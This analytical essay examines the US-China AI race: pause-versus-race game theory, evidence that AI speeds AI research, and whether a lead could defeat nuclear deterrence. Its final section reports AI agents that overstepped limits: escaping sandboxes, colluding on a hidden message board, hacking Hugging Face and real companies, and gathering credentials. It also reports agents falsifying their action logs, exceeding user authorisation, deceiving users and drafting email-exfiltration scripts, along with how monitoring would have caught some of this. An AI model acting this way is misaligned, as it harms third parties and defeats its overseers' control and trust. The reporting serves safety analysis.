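Above that point a mutual pause is the only stable outcome, whereas evenly matched states would need C to be above 8.9. A moderate lead can therefore make a pause more secure, because the laggard knows that the leader will pause whatever the laggard does. This resembles Aschenbrenner's claim that a comfortable lead gives the leader room for caution. But the laggard in this model can only race or pause. If it could also bomb data centres, as in the three-outcome argument, the same lead might make war more likely.

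### How far to trust the thresholds

When both states "pause" in the model, one of them still builds superintelligence, and does so with perfect safety. If the two states are level, each has a 50 per cent chance of supremacy. A pause in this model is therefore a slow and careful race rather than a permanent halt in which nobody wins.

This affects which government would be harder to persuade. In the model it is the laggard, because a mutual pause leaves it with an 88 per cent chance of losing. A permanent halt would spare the laggard that likely defeat and deny the leader a likely victory, so the leader might be the one to refuse. If the United States is ahead, the model implies that Beijing would be harder to persuade, but much of the difficulty may lie in Washington.

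The model also has no outcome in which AI progress plateaus before either state reaches superintelligence. Roussel and his co-authors describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100 per cent. A higher σ therefore makes the winner harder to predict but doesn't make it more likely that both programmes fail.

Nobody has measured C, W or s, and the thresholds are sensitive to all three. For level states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, if racing carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 15, the C at which a mutual pause becomes stable rises from 1.6 to about 2.9, but the C at which only a pause is stable falls from 8.9 to about 5.2. This happens because s sets both how dangerous it is to race and how much speed a state gains by racing. In reality, a shortcut might save a lot of time at little risk, or little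 time at great risk.

The paper cites open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the founding of government AI safety institutes as evidence that leaders increasingly fear losing control. These show that concern has spread, but not whether a president would accept a rival's supremacy to avoid a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, which is what a value of C would have to represent.

States are not single actors either. Roussel and his co-authors note that an American president faces an election every four years and may put short-term advantage ahead of the country's long-term interest. A government must also control several companies that are racing one another. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three laboratories moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model,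 when the laboratories race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If all three follow a rule limiting the share of computing power they spend on capability research, the transition lengthens to 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent.

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions borrowed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so Gan's figures are not forecasts. The comparison between policies is more useful. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and risk falls much less than under a common rule. A government that promised a foreign rival that it would slow down would therefore have to hold every leading laboratory at home to the slower pace.

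Another simplification is that each state chooses only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, lets players change speed at any moment. In its model, two firms develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of what safety research can handle. The firms can race or pace themselves, meaning that a leader stops at some point and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up.

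The results follow the same pattern as those for evenly matched states in the moratorium model. Only racing is stable at low risk, both racing and pacing are stable at intermediate risk, and only pacing is stable at high risk. The pattern is more credible because two such different models produce it, although neither can show how high the risk actually is. Fudenberg and Koh write about firms but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

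Faster progress in safety research favours pacing, but a race could still be stable even if safety research advanced almost as fast as the firms could develop AI. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its newest systems until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more to gain by racing.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes the common claim that governments cannot stop because the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It responds to Aschenbrenner's argument that either side could too easily break out of a treaty, and to a version of that argument by the commentator Hunter Ash. Ash contends that nuclear deterrence is no guide, because a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, while building a superintelligent system already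 amounts to using it. If a rival builds one in secret and keeps control of it, he argues, the other side will have nothing left to retaliate with. He concludes that the case for restraint fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50 per cent.

The essay's model is simpler than the one by Roussel and his co-authors, and it does represent a real halt. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get a payoff of 0. If only one side builds it, that side wins unless it loses control. If both build it, they are equally likely to be first. The essay assumes that losing to the rival is as bad as winning is good.

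Suppose that winning is worth 1, that losing control would be a catastrophe D times as bad as winning is good, and that the builder loses control with probability q. A state whose rival has halted then has an expected payoff of (1 − q) − qD from building. If q is greater than 1 / (1 + D), this payoff is less than 0, the value of a mutual halt, and the race is a trust dilemma.

Ash's figure of 50 per cent is therefore right only if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. If it is nine times as bad, the turning point is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent. The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. On their estimates, a mutual halt would be stable if they thought a catastrophe was more than nine times as bad as winning is good.

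This model and the moratorium model give roughly similar results when put on the same scale. With a 15 per cent risk, the essay's formula makes a halt stable once a catastrophe is about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. In the model by Roussel and his co-authors, the equivalent figure for level states is about 4.2. It is lower because a state in that model can still lose if it races while its rival pauses.

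Each side prefers a race to a mutual halt if the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of losing and the risk of disaster is very low. Game theorists call this deadlock. According to the essay, one side can be in deadlock when the other is not, for instance because it is the favourite to win. A government in that position would race even if it were reassured about its rival's behaviour.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, likewise doubts that the situation is clearly an arms race, because going fast may not serve even a selfish competitor. Some competitors talk as if they agree. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recount that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause that all his rivals were certain to join. He replied, "I think so." A competitor in a prisoner's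 dilemma would want to keep racing even if every rival paused. But a willingness to pause is easy to announce while nobody is offering to join in.

The best reply to the essay is about trust rather than its payoffs. Passing the turning point makes a mutual halt possible, but a state will halt only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Under the essay's payoffs, if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good and the risk of losing control is 12 per cent, just above the turning point, a state should halt only if it is at least 81 per cent sure that its rival will. At a 20 per cent risk, 44 per cent is enough.

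How bad it would be to lose the race also affects the confidence needed. According to the essay, it does not affect the turning point, since nobody loses to a rival that has halted. In the example with a 20 per cent risk, the required confidence rises from 44 to 67 per cent if losing is four times as bad as winning is good. Much of Ash's worry about a secret project therefore still applies.

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, made a formal version of this reply a month before the essay appeared. It studies two firms that can stop for good and still earn profits from the technology they have already built. Each firm suspects the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case most favourable to restraint, in which two sane firms would both prefer to stop at once if each knew the other would.

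If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster. At intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both stable outcomes. Trust must be high before it becomes very unlikely that two sane firms will race for ever. So even if both superpowers would prefer a halt, their race could still end in loss of control, just because each thinks the other is too reckless to join one.

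Better monitoring usually helps. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, one can stop first and rely on the other to follow. If detection is very slow, the race can continue forever even between firms that each trust the other to be sane. But at intermediate trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse. Each firm then loses little by continuing until it confirms that the other has stopped, so neither wants to stop first. Stopping becomes safe again only when detection is faster still. The kind of information also matters in these models, because knowing how close a rival is can encourage a sprint, while learning promptly that it has stopped makes it easier to follow. This is why proposals for a halt emphasise verification so heavily.

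All of these models assume that players weigh risks and rewards consistently, but one experiment gives reason to doubt this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played an imaginary AI race in pairs. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A race lasted at least five rounds and could then end after any round.

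The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the groups facing 60 and 90 per cent. A player's general appetite for risk did not predict unsafe choices either. They then searched the data for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and that those who were behind tended to choose it more often than those who were ahead.

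Patterns found after the planned tests failed need confirmation in a new experiment. The players were also private individuals risking only their own winnings, whereas a leader who races endangers everyone. If heads of government react similarly, though, a growing fear of catastrophe may restrain them less than the thresholds imply, and a rival's latest breakthrough may push them harder to sprint.

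## Measurements of AI progress and whether a lead would become dominance

Game-theory models assign a value to winning the race, but they cannot show that the winner would dominate anyone. For a lead in AI to give one nuclear power control over another, four things have to be true. AI-driven research must compound, so that the leader's advantage grows. The lead must survive imitation and theft. The leader must turn better AI into military power before the laggard catches up. That power must be able to defeat the laggard's nuclear deterrent.

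### Whether AI-driven research compounds

AI systems already do a good deal of the work of building AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude counts as leading a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic has found no area of its research in which Claude works without people.

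Anthropic rated its own work, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges that laboratories have no standard way to measure automation and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The index measures how much of the work Claude does, not how fast the research advances. If the remaining problems get harder, a laboratory could automate more of its research without progressing faster.

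OpenAI published similar measurements in *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

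The parts of research that AI cannot do limit how much it can speed up the whole. Suppose AI did four-fifths of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed. The project would still take a fifth of the original time, so research could go at most five times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

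Even so, the gain may be large. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as they did in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output. He assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

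Faster research does not have to compound. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when an acceleration would sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if a laboratory got no more staff or chips. They follow a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and more research produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if:

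(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. If the product of the terms is below 1, each cycle of the loop adds less than the last and the acceleration fades.

The first term compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a model needs less computing power to reach a given level of capability. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this term at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many tests. They estimate the third term at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about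 4.5 ECI points.

Nobody has measured how much each extra ECI point raises research effort. For one doubling of algorithmic efficiency to lead to another, the required increase works out at about 15 per cent per point. At that rate, 4.5 extra points would roughly double research effort, which would double algorithmic efficiency again.

They then roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a compounded gain of about 9 per cent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high. They concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops were "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining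 acceleration, although they seemed to be getting stronger.

This conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they list a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth. With tenfold growth and the other figures unchanged, the threshold falls from 15 to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent estimate exceeds. If Claude has only doubled productivity, however, the estimate falls to about 4 per cent, below both thresholds. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones.

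METR published a newer estimate on 5 November 2026, after an 11-week assessment that drew on interviews, confidential research and data from unreleased models. It found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range for that figure as roughly 1.3 to 3. METR thought AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, but called that share uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

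METR's finding is consistent with the September calculation, because AI could nearly double the pace of research once without making the next doubling any easier. But METR also found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

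Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" requires capabilities to improve, or be about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In the filing for its stock-market listing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks the company already has. METR's central figure is just under two, and its range is consistent with both views.

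Whether the pace of progress jumps once or keeps compounding matters a great deal in a race. If the laggard follows the leader's exact path six months behind, the gap between them always equals the leader's most recent six months of progress. The table shows that gap in months of progress at the original pace.

| What happens to the pace | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
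| It stays the same | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It rises once, to 1.9 times the original | 6 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| It doubles every six months | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| It halves every six months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

After a single jump in the pace of AI progress like the one METR measured, the gap between the leader and the laggard widens and then holds steady. But if the pace keeps doubling, a six-month lead is equivalent to four years of ordinary progress by the end of the second year.

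In every row the laggard still reaches each level six months after the leader. The delay grows only if the laggard's research speeds up less than the leader's, for instance because it has fewer chips to run AI researchers on. All these measurements come from American companies, so they do not show whether Chinese laboratories are speeding up at the same rate.

Outsiders might also learn too late which row applies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), published on 30 November 2026, points out that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

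### How large the lead is

One common comparison comes from Arena, a website where people see answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best American model in March 2026, from Anthropic, had a rating of 1,503, while the best models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek had 1,449 and 1,424. The 54-point gap between the Anthropic and Alibaba models means that voters would prefer the Anthropic model's answer about 58 per cent of the time.

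The same report compares closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best closed model led the best open one by 3.3 per cent in March 2026, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024. If that percentage refers to Arena ratings, the gap is about 50 points, about the same as the gap between the United States and China. A state with enough chips can always download the best open model, so it need never be further behind the best closed model than the best open model is.

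Both gaps look small, but neither measures what would matter most in a race. Most Arena voters judge everyday answers, so a model that was far better at hacking or AI research might win few extra votes. The ratings also leave out models that companies use internally before releasing them. Those models speed up research, and if a company kept its best one secret, its lead could be much larger than the ratings show. The ratings also date from March 2026, which is a long time ago at the current pace of AI progress.

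**Chips.** According to Segal's figures for May 2025, the United States had about five times as much AI computing power as China. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year, and that better algorithms cut the amount needed for a given ability to a third each year. Together, these are equivalent to multiplying computing power by 12 to 15 each year. At that rate, a country with a fifth of the computing power would be roughly seven to eight months behind if it used the same algorithms and devoted the same share of its chips to its largest model.

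Chips also affect the discovery of algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest on experiments and other work that did not directly produce a public model. They also cite evidence that algorithmic progress is faster for very large models than for small ones. If so, a country that is short of chips gains less from the same ideas.

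The American advantage in chips may not last. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China could make adequate AI chips without the most advanced manufacturing equipment, which US export controls bar it from buying. He estimated that the performance per dollar of Huawei's Ascend 910B was only two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip's. He expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would. He noted that in the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

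**Imitation.** A laggard usually has an easier task than a leader because it knows what is possible and can often read how it was done. It can build on open models. Aschenbrenner notes that one Chinese model, Yi-34B, had essentially the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2. A laggard can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. The leader can limit imitation by publishing less and keeping its best models private, but it then gives up revenue that helps pay for the next model.

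**Espionage.** Aschenbrenner expected the United States to gain an advantage in algorithms equivalent to a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. At the rate of progress above, that is a lead of between ten months and nearly two years. But he also thought security at American laboratories was so weak that China could easily steal the algorithms. If China stole the weights of a model able to automate AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion without training one itself. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

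Stealing a model would erase a lead in algorithms much more completely than a lead in chips, because the thief would still need chips to run it. Mint reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A thief with a fifth of the chips might run only 6,000. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, so the number of agents a country can run may become more important.

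### How quickly better AI becomes military power

A superintelligent system might design a better missile interceptor in an afternoon, but an army cannot use the design until somebody has built the factory, made the interceptors and trained people or robots to operate them. In his paper for the Perry World House collection, James Fearon argues that there will almost always be a lag between an AI system's idea and its military use. Engineers must solve production problems, and commanders must make thousands of decisions about how to organise their forces around the new weapon. The people involved also have different goals and information, and better technical advice does not change that.

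The civilian economy offers some evidence for this. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, 90% of whom reported that AI had had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, even though AI capabilities rose enormously in that time. An army at war would probably adopt new tools faster than a firm in peacetime, as Ukraine did with drones, but drones were fairly simple and factories could already make them.

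If both countries need three years to turn a design into a working force, a leader that finishes its design six months earlier will also field the weapon six months earlier. A long delay does give the rival more time to notice the weapon and prepare for it. The leader can also lose its advantage if its industry is slower. Suppose the United States is six months ahead in AI but takes 36 months to field a new weapon, while China takes 24. China would then field the weapon six months before the United States. Amodei saw this danger in China's industrial base.

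Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence would transform industry too. Robots would build factories that make more robots, economies might grow by tens of per cent a year, and the leader could produce billions of drones. But he expects the economic gap to take up to a decade to become overwhelming. A country would therefore need to hold its lead for years, rather than six months, to gain much this way.

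For a lead of months, his argument relies on weapons that need less industrial production. He suggests that the first superintelligent systems could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking, or threaten its leaders and people with small drone swarms and engineered diseases. Hacking is the most plausible of these because software needs no factory. It also fits the progress that Cunningham and colleagues expect first, since they think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in areas where a computer can quickly check the results, such as software and mathematics, than in messier ones.

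Fearon accepts that a country whose AI could disable enemy communications and sensors while protecting its own might gain a large advantage in a conventional war, at least briefly, but he doubts the country could count on that advantage. Commanders on both sides would wonder whether the enemy had already broken into their systems. If both sides had similar AI, that uncertainty might make them less willing to start a complicated operation.

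He also guesses that AI would help defenders more than attackers in a conventional war, because attacking forces must cross open ground, where better sensors can find them and more accurate weapons can hit them. An early leader might still seize or hold territory that belongs to a country without nuclear weapons, or that a nuclear state does not consider vital. His example is Azerbaijan's use of drones in Nagorno-Karabakh, which falls far short of controlling a rival superpower.

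### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear second strike

After an attack, a nuclear deterrent needs only a working chain of command and enough surviving weapons to make retaliation unbearable. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a state has a decisive strategic advantage only if it can reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level.

The two main ways to do this are to destroy or disable the weapons before launch and to stop them after launch. Fearon thinks neither is likely to work against a state that arranges its forces well.

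**Submarines and mobile launchers.** Missile submarines hide in the ocean, and truck-mounted launchers can move between hiding places on land. Both survive because an attacker does not know where they are. AI could weaken this protection, as Aschenbrenner expects, by combining faint signals from many sensors.

But the attacker has to find nearly everything and destroy it at almost the same time. Suppose the defender has 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 33 per cent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 99 per cent, it would need a success rate of about 99.99 per cent against each target. In practice the outcomes would not be independent, since one software fault might spoil the whole attack, or one breakthrough in sensors might expose every submarine.

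The attacker also cannot rehearse a simultaneous attack on another country's entire arsenal, although engineers can test a submarine detector. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the odds of success. The defender can add decoys, keep bombers in the air or move submarines to waters that the enemy cannot enter. Fearon passes on a suggestion that Russia could use Lake Baikal and the United States Lake Superior. He also cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that combining all the necessary sensor data may be impossible for any computer in practice.

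**Missile defence.** An attacker that could shoot down every surviving missile would not need to find them all first. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Fearon considers a perfect defence even harder to achieve than a perfect first strike, because the state under attack can choose how to get round it. That state could use decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, or weapons that don't rely on missiles at all. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of concern about American missile defences. A desperate state might even smuggle small nuclear weapons into its enemy's territory in advance.

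**Command networks.** Missiles are useless if nobody can order their launch, so a cyberattack on the command system might disarm a country without destroying any weapons. The standard protection is an air gap, or physical separation from outside networks. Some messages must still travel by radio, especially to submarines, but Fearon expects strong encryption and printed code tables to protect them. He adds that disabling communications would work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender restored contact.

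An air gap would not protect the officers who control the weapons from an AI that could brainwash or blackmail them, and Fearon admits that he has no answer to this. He considers such mind control fanciful, and says that if it existed, nuclear weapons might not be among the world's five biggest problems.

Patell and Guest report that Coates, in a forthcoming paper, considers it unlikely that sole possession of powerful AI would give a decisive strategic advantage, because too many technical conditions would have to hold at once. They also cite a 2025 work by Winter-Levy and Lalwani on how demanding these conditions are.

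Aschenbrenner could reply that this describes only the limits of technology that people can imagine today. He expects superintelligence to make new kinds of weapon possible, such as a way to remotely deactivate all nuclear weapons. Nobody can rule that out. Fearon responds that if superintelligence could do anything physics allows, it would make no sense for a government to race for it, because no safeguard would be strong enough for anyone to trust even their own leaders with it.

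A better objection to Fearon is that he shows a nuclear state has many possible countermeasures, but not that it would adopt them soon enough. China might not see the need for more decoys or a stricter air gap until American AI had found its submarines. Fearon acknowledges that speed matters for protecting conventional missile forces, and the same reasoning applies to nuclear ones.

The attacker would also need time to build vast numbers of sensors, drones or interceptors, while the defender could disperse its launchers or put bombers in the air within days. New submarines take years to build, but a deterrent does not depend only on them. A disarming attack is therefore most plausible if it relies mainly on software, the target has not prepared, and the attacker is willing to act on an untested plan.

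A deterrent that survives does not protect everything. Fearon compares war between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. With nuclear weapons, he argues, conflict becomes more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may win. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and the United States has not managed to make it give them up.

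The same logic suggests that a laggard with nuclear weapons could keep its government and core territory. It might still lose allies and markets, or lose disputes over things the leader cared about more than it did. The leader could become far richer and more influential than any state today and still be unable to make its rival switch off its data centres. That would be a lopsided version of a lasting balance, and a laggard that kept its own programme might eventually catch up.

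### Which links are strongest, and what a plateau would change

The best-supported claim in the chain is that AI now speeds up AI research, which is supported by two companies' own figures and METR's assessment. There is much less evidence that the acceleration will sustain itself. The United States appears to be ahead, but public ratings cannot show how many months ahead its best internal systems are. Except in hacking, where a lead could matter much sooner, the evidence on whether a lead would become military power comes mostly from earlier technologies. The claim that superintelligence would defeat a nuclear deterrent has the weakest support, because it depends on weapons that don't yet exist and an attack that nobody can test.

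The links depend on each other, so doubts about them can't simply be added together. If progress doubled every few months, the leader might get far enough ahead to attack before its rival had made its submarines and command systems safer. The rival would have years to do this if progress instead doubled once and then levelled off.

A lead would be less likely to become dominance if AI progress plateaued. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has considered the possibility that progress stalls, either because current methods stop yielding gains or because energy and chips run short. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because it has not seen progress level off so far. The two causes would affect the race differently.

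If the methods themselves stopped yielding gains, the lagging country would close most of the gap, as in the last row of the table. Both countries would end up with similar AI, and the advantage would go to whichever used it better in its factories and armed forces. Narrow systems for tracking submarines could still threaten deterrence, but governments would have more time to respond.

If chips ran short while algorithms kept improving, the country with more chips could stay ahead for longer. If neither side's computing power grew, better algorithms alone would take about 18 months to make up for a fivefold disadvantage, compared with the seven to eight months calculated above. A shortage of electricity might favour China, if it kept adding power stations faster than the United States. In the first three months of 2026, at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of local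 opposition, according to a report that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

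## Observed AI behaviour and whether the winner would keep control

A state that wins the race gains power only if its AI does what the state wants. Racing makes this harder to ensure, because there is less time for testing and a state that expects to lose has little reason to be cautious. Secrecy also makes it harder, because it keeps out not only rivals who would copy a system but also independent researchers who might find a fault in it.

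In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. These companies compete for customers rather than world power, so the pressures on them are mild compared with those in a race between states.

### How a system can learn the wrong goal

Engineers shape a modern AI system's goals indirectly, through training. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, they give the system tasks, score its attempts and adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The score is only a stand-in for what they want. If a test checks only whether the answers are right, a system can get full marks by finding the answer key. Researchers call this reward hacking, and training encourages it whenever the scoring fails to detect it.

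Rendall and colleagues point out that many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. A system that aims to help its users and one that aims for high scores may act identically until they are given a task on which cheating would raise the score. Tests may not reveal the difference, because leading systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour.

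A system with the wrong goal can be dangerous without being hostile. Computing power, money and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable system might seek them whatever it was trying to do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit security flaws by giving tens of thousands of agents (copies of a model that work on a task by themselves) a difficult set of hacking exercises. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

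According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some of those 198 were impossible. Agents stuck on these exercises rarely gave up and began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for one another, and 93 per cent of the exercises they discussed were among the 198.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on this unauthorised message board and about 700 in the attack. Within hours the agents could produce the answer to any exercise, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

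The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat. The attack involved more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. OpenAI also found that some agents refused and left. One agent stopped because it doubted that it had permission, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead.

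Some agents stopped working on their own exercises and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group, a limited example of seeking power as a means to another goal. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. METR saw only small trials of this, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. But a developer that uses such records to supervise its AI can do so less reliably if the AI can change them.

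OpenAI also missed early warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how serious this was, and the tests soon resumed. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents then gained administrator control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network before a security alert on 19 July led staff to investigate. These mistakes show that a company can have evidence of a dangerous fault for weeks without acting on it. They do not prove that racing makes companies careless, because OpenAI does not say that competition caused them.

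### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 runs. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

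These breaches began with a human error. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a connection open. The models therefore tended to treat the real companies they found as part of the exercise.

The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the targets were real, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, dismissed it and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model broke into one company, concluded that the company was real and stopped.

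Anthropic regards the breaches as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which an AI's goals differ from what its makers intended. It found no model pursuing a goal of its own. That explanation fits the newest model well, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because Opus 4.7 continued after the misunderstanding had cleared up. Anthropic also suggests that more advanced models may respond better, but warns that three incidents are too few to establish this.

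### Persistence and obedience

GPT-6.1 Astra gives reason to doubt that newer systems will reliably behave better. OpenAI shelved the model's October release in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to exceed what users had authorised without checking with them, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI found more deceptive behaviour in it than in its predecessor.

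The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles while staying within its permissions. An agent needs some persistence to be useful, but one that never gives up may treat its user's limits as another obstacle. A racing state would see the benefits of persistence immediately, in faster research, but might not notice the danger until something went wrong.

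Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found GPT-6.1's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

Fixing one fault can also create another. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspects the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in their input. If so, developers need to retest after each correction, which is difficult when they are in a hurry.

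### How well safeguards work today

The July tests ran without many of the safeguards that protect OpenAI's public products. When OpenAI later repeated the exercises with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also calculated that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked what its models did.

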